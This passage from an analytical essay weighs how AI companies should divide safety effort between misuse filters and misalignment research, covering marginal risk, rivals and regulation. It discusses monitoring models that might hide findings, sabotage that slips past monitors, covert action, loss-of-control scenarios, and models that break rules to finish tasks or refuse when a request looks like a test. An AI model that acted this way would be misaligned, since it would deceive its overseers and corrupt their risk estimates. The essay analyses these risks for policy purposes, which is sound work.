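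If a remedy is cheap, that is a reason to fund it early, but not a reason to give it the largest share of the budget. For example, Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers are already cheap to run, and once they cover all of its traffic, doubling their budget might achieve little.

The essay claims that a model which refuses harmful commands from a cunning adversary would almost certainly not cause unintended harm either. A commenter objects that this abandons the problem of controlling AI. The objection is sound, because a model could refuse every criminal request and still break rules to finish a legitimate task. It could also refuse because the request looks like a test. A company that has not yet installed basic filters should put misuse first, but the case for doing so weakens with each filter it adds.

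### Misalignment first

Collman and colleagues point out that in mature fields such as nuclear power, the worst possible accident falls far short of human extinction, and the system under assessment can't subvert the assessment. They conclude that AI companies should meet a higher standard than those industries, but that the companies fall well below it. People who prioritize misalignment usually add that it will take a long time to solve.

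Misuse, like misalignment, can do irreversible harm. Nobody can recall an engineered virus, and a dictator with an obedient AI army might never lose power. The severity of such outcomes is already part of *r*, so a company that gives misalignment extra weight for being catastrophic may count the same harm twice. But a company has to act on weaker evidence when a harm is irreversible, whether it comes from misuse or misalignment, because it can't learn from a permanent loss of control the way it can from its first few cases of fraud or petty hacking.

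If alignment is slow to solve, work should start early, but each unit of work achieves less. Starting now makes sense if the results will still apply to later models, which companies may train quite differently. A company could instead wait for AI systems to speed up the research, but it would then depend on those systems to do alignment research honestly before anyone had shown that they were aligned.

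The concern that a misaligned model could corrupt other safeguards is harder to answer. Anthropic expects that AI systems might eventually do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and defences against misuse already rely on models. When Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations for weapons requests, a Claude model did most of the reading. If that model had been hiding things, the company's estimates of both misuse and misalignment risk would have been wrong.

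People can corrupt safeguards too, by retraining a model whose weights they control. This is another reason to protect the weights, but a company still needs to know whether its monitoring models are honest. Alignment research therefore becomes more valuable as a company hands more of its safety work to AI, even if it cares only about misuse.

### No fixed split

The alternative is to set no fixed ratio, start with defences that address both risks, and add specialised ones as models reach certain abilities. Richard Ngo's proposal to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment leads towards this approach, as does Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's call for strategies that lower the risk of an AI takeover without giving people finer control over what AI systems do.

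Such a plan can also vary by developer. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for those that fall well short. A company that releases its weights can't filter its users' requests afterwards, so it has more reason to remove dangerous knowledge before release.

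Triggers work badly for slow work. A company can turn on a classifier in response to a test result, but developing a mature science of alignment takes years. Triggers can also come too late, as in the July attack. And if crossing a threshold brings heavy burdens, a company has a reason not to disclose that it has crossed one.

A flexible plan also makes it easy to neglect a risk quietly, because a company can always say that the trigger for more alignment work hasn't been met. The most defensible plan therefore seems to be to build shared defences first, tie product safeguards to triggers, and maintain a minimum level of misalignment research regardless of triggers. The example supports such a minimum, because underestimating misalignment is worse than overestimating it.

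### When rivals offer the same ability

A developer might spend less on preventing misuse because attackers can use other developers' models. In the earlier misuse example, filters stopped 95 percent of 20 attempts a year, or 19. If the attackers behind 15 of those attempts could get equally good help from a rival's unguarded model, the filters would prevent only 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 attacks a year on average, a quarter as many.

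Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published frameworks refer to this kind of reasoning. They say it requires that attackers know the other model can help them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the last condition unlikely, since models have different strengths. An attacker may also stick with a famous product because he doesn't know that an obscure open model would serve him better, or because he can't run it.

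The company must also judge its rival's model correctly, which is difficult because developers keep some safeguards secret and struggle to assess even their own. OpenAI's framework therefore allows it to relax safeguards only if it has first rigorously confirmed the rival's position, publicly acknowledges the change, and remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

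Total risk can climb even if each company judges correctly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small additions to risk could accumulate and lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, points out that a developer can make any addition look small by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1 percent a month would together add 10 percent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a trap in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

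The argument is still partly right about misuse. When a comparable open-weight model exists, extra effort on a company's own filters may achieve less than the same effort on a defense that works whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Measuring only the risk a model adds works much less well for misalignment. A rival's carelessness doesn't remove the danger that a company's own model will sabotage the company. In an example from Williams and colleagues, two models each carry a 1 percent chance of a loss-of-control event. Together they could roughly double the risk, to 1.99 percent if the chances are independent (1 − 0.99²). Escaped models might also exchange code and strategies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly argues that measuring only added risk suits dangers AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, better than dangers it creates, such as rogue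 AI.

There are two exceptions. One is when the total risk is already enormous. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagines developers who are each 80 percent likely to build a superintelligence, with only a 10 percent chance that the first to succeed has aligned it well enough. The chance of doom is 72 percent with one developer, 86.4 percent with two and 89.3 percent with three. The third adds less than 3 percentage points only because the risk from the first two is already so high.

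The other exception arises when developers use such similar methods that their models would all be safe or all be dangerous. Another developer then adds little risk, but alignment research becomes more valuable, because a published method that fixed one company's models might fix everyone's. A company's filters protect only its own product. So the presence of rivals is some reason to move effort from filters to alignment research the company is willing to share.

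### Findings that should change the split

In the invented example, new evidence that multiplies one risk by a factor *f* should move ln(*f*)/0.3 of the ten units of effort towards that risk, as long as both sides still get something. Each doubling therefore moves about 2.3 units. The table starts from the nearly even split, with 5.1 units for misalignment and no shared measure. The assumed effects are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

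| Finding | Assumed effect | Units moved |
|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory trial shows that current models greatly help novices | Misuse risk doubles | 2.3 to misuse |
| An equally large trial shows no meaningful help | Misuse risk falls by a quarter | 1.0 to misalignment |
| Attackers get past the filters 10 percent of the time, not 5 | Misuse risk doubles | 2.3 to misuse |
| Half of would-be attackers could use an equally good open model | The misuse risk that the company can affect halves | 2.3 away from its own filters |
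| Monitors miss 40 percent of sabotage attempts, not 20 | Misalignment risk doubles | 2.3 to misalignment |
| A model proves able to act covertly | Misalignment risk quadruples | 4.6 to misalignment |
| A verified test finds no harmful disposition | Misalignment risk falls by 45 percent | 2.0 to misuse |
| Minor incidents become more common but no more severe | Misalignment risk rises by a tenth | 0.3 to misalignment |

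The two trial results have unequal effects because one is more informative than the other. Large uplift among novices suggests that more experienced attackers could benefit too, but a company can learn little about those attackers from a null result. Biological risk is also only part of misuse risk. If it were half, it would have to triple for total misuse risk to double.

To verify a test of dispositions, researchers would have to plant hidden goals in some models, train those models to pass tests, and show that a separate team could still identify nine in ten of them without flagging harmless models. A pass would then make a harmful disposition about ten times less likely. The assumption in the table is that the test covers half of the misalignment risk, because goals that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones. Cutting that half by 90 percent would reduce the total misalignment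 risk by 45 percent.

Such a test would also let alignment researchers see which of their methods work. If that halved *k* for misalignment, about one of the two units should move back. If a model failed the test, the company should stop using it and find out why before it reconsiders budgets.

Discovering that a model can act covertly would change the justified split of effort the most, because Anthropic's case for low misalignment risk, and METR's agreement with it, depend heavily on the models' limited abilities. A count of minor incidents would change the split little, because the count depends so much on how hard a company looks for them.

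### Who should decide

Companies currently make this decision, and they stand to lose much less than everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb to the control of AI agents. Under broad assumptions, the best level of security spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss it protects against. The curve in the invented example stays within the same limit. If a company's expected loss from a disaster is $1 billion, it should spend at most about $370 million on prevention. If the public's expected loss is $100 billion, the limit is about $37 billion. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore probably spend too little on both misuse and misalignment.

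Commercial pressure also distorts the split, though not always in the same direction. Filters against misuse annoy customers when they block honest requests. Training agents not to cheat makes them more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to do that part of alignment. Searching for hidden misaligned dispositions brings in no sales and might delay a launch. Anthropic writes that its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Its Responsible Scaling Officer has the job of making sure safety work gets enough resources.

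Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest it could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would set a minimum level of effort for misalignment research, and outsiders could check it more easily than a promise to try hard.

Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines and manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A regulator could similarly set a limit for each AI risk and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it. This would be better than a legally required ratio of misuse to misalignment spending, which companies could satisfy by relabelling shared work.

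A numerical limit on risk is feasible for some kinds of misuse, but no regulator could yet verify one for loss of control, which has no relevant historical data. Rules for loss of control would have to require particular work instead, such as monitoring all internal use and testing the monitors. Regulators should also be wary of letting companies trade one risk against another. Some industries accept an added risk if the operator has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. An AI company could use that principle to justify a rise in misalignment risk that nobody can measure by pointing to a well-measured fall in misuse risk.

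Outside reviewers could check a company's reasoning, but Ziosi and colleagues cite studies in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating assignments from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and requires its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the reviewer. But it requires a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model has reached the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. Anthropic also writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge every relevant developer's safety arguments, including Anthropic's.
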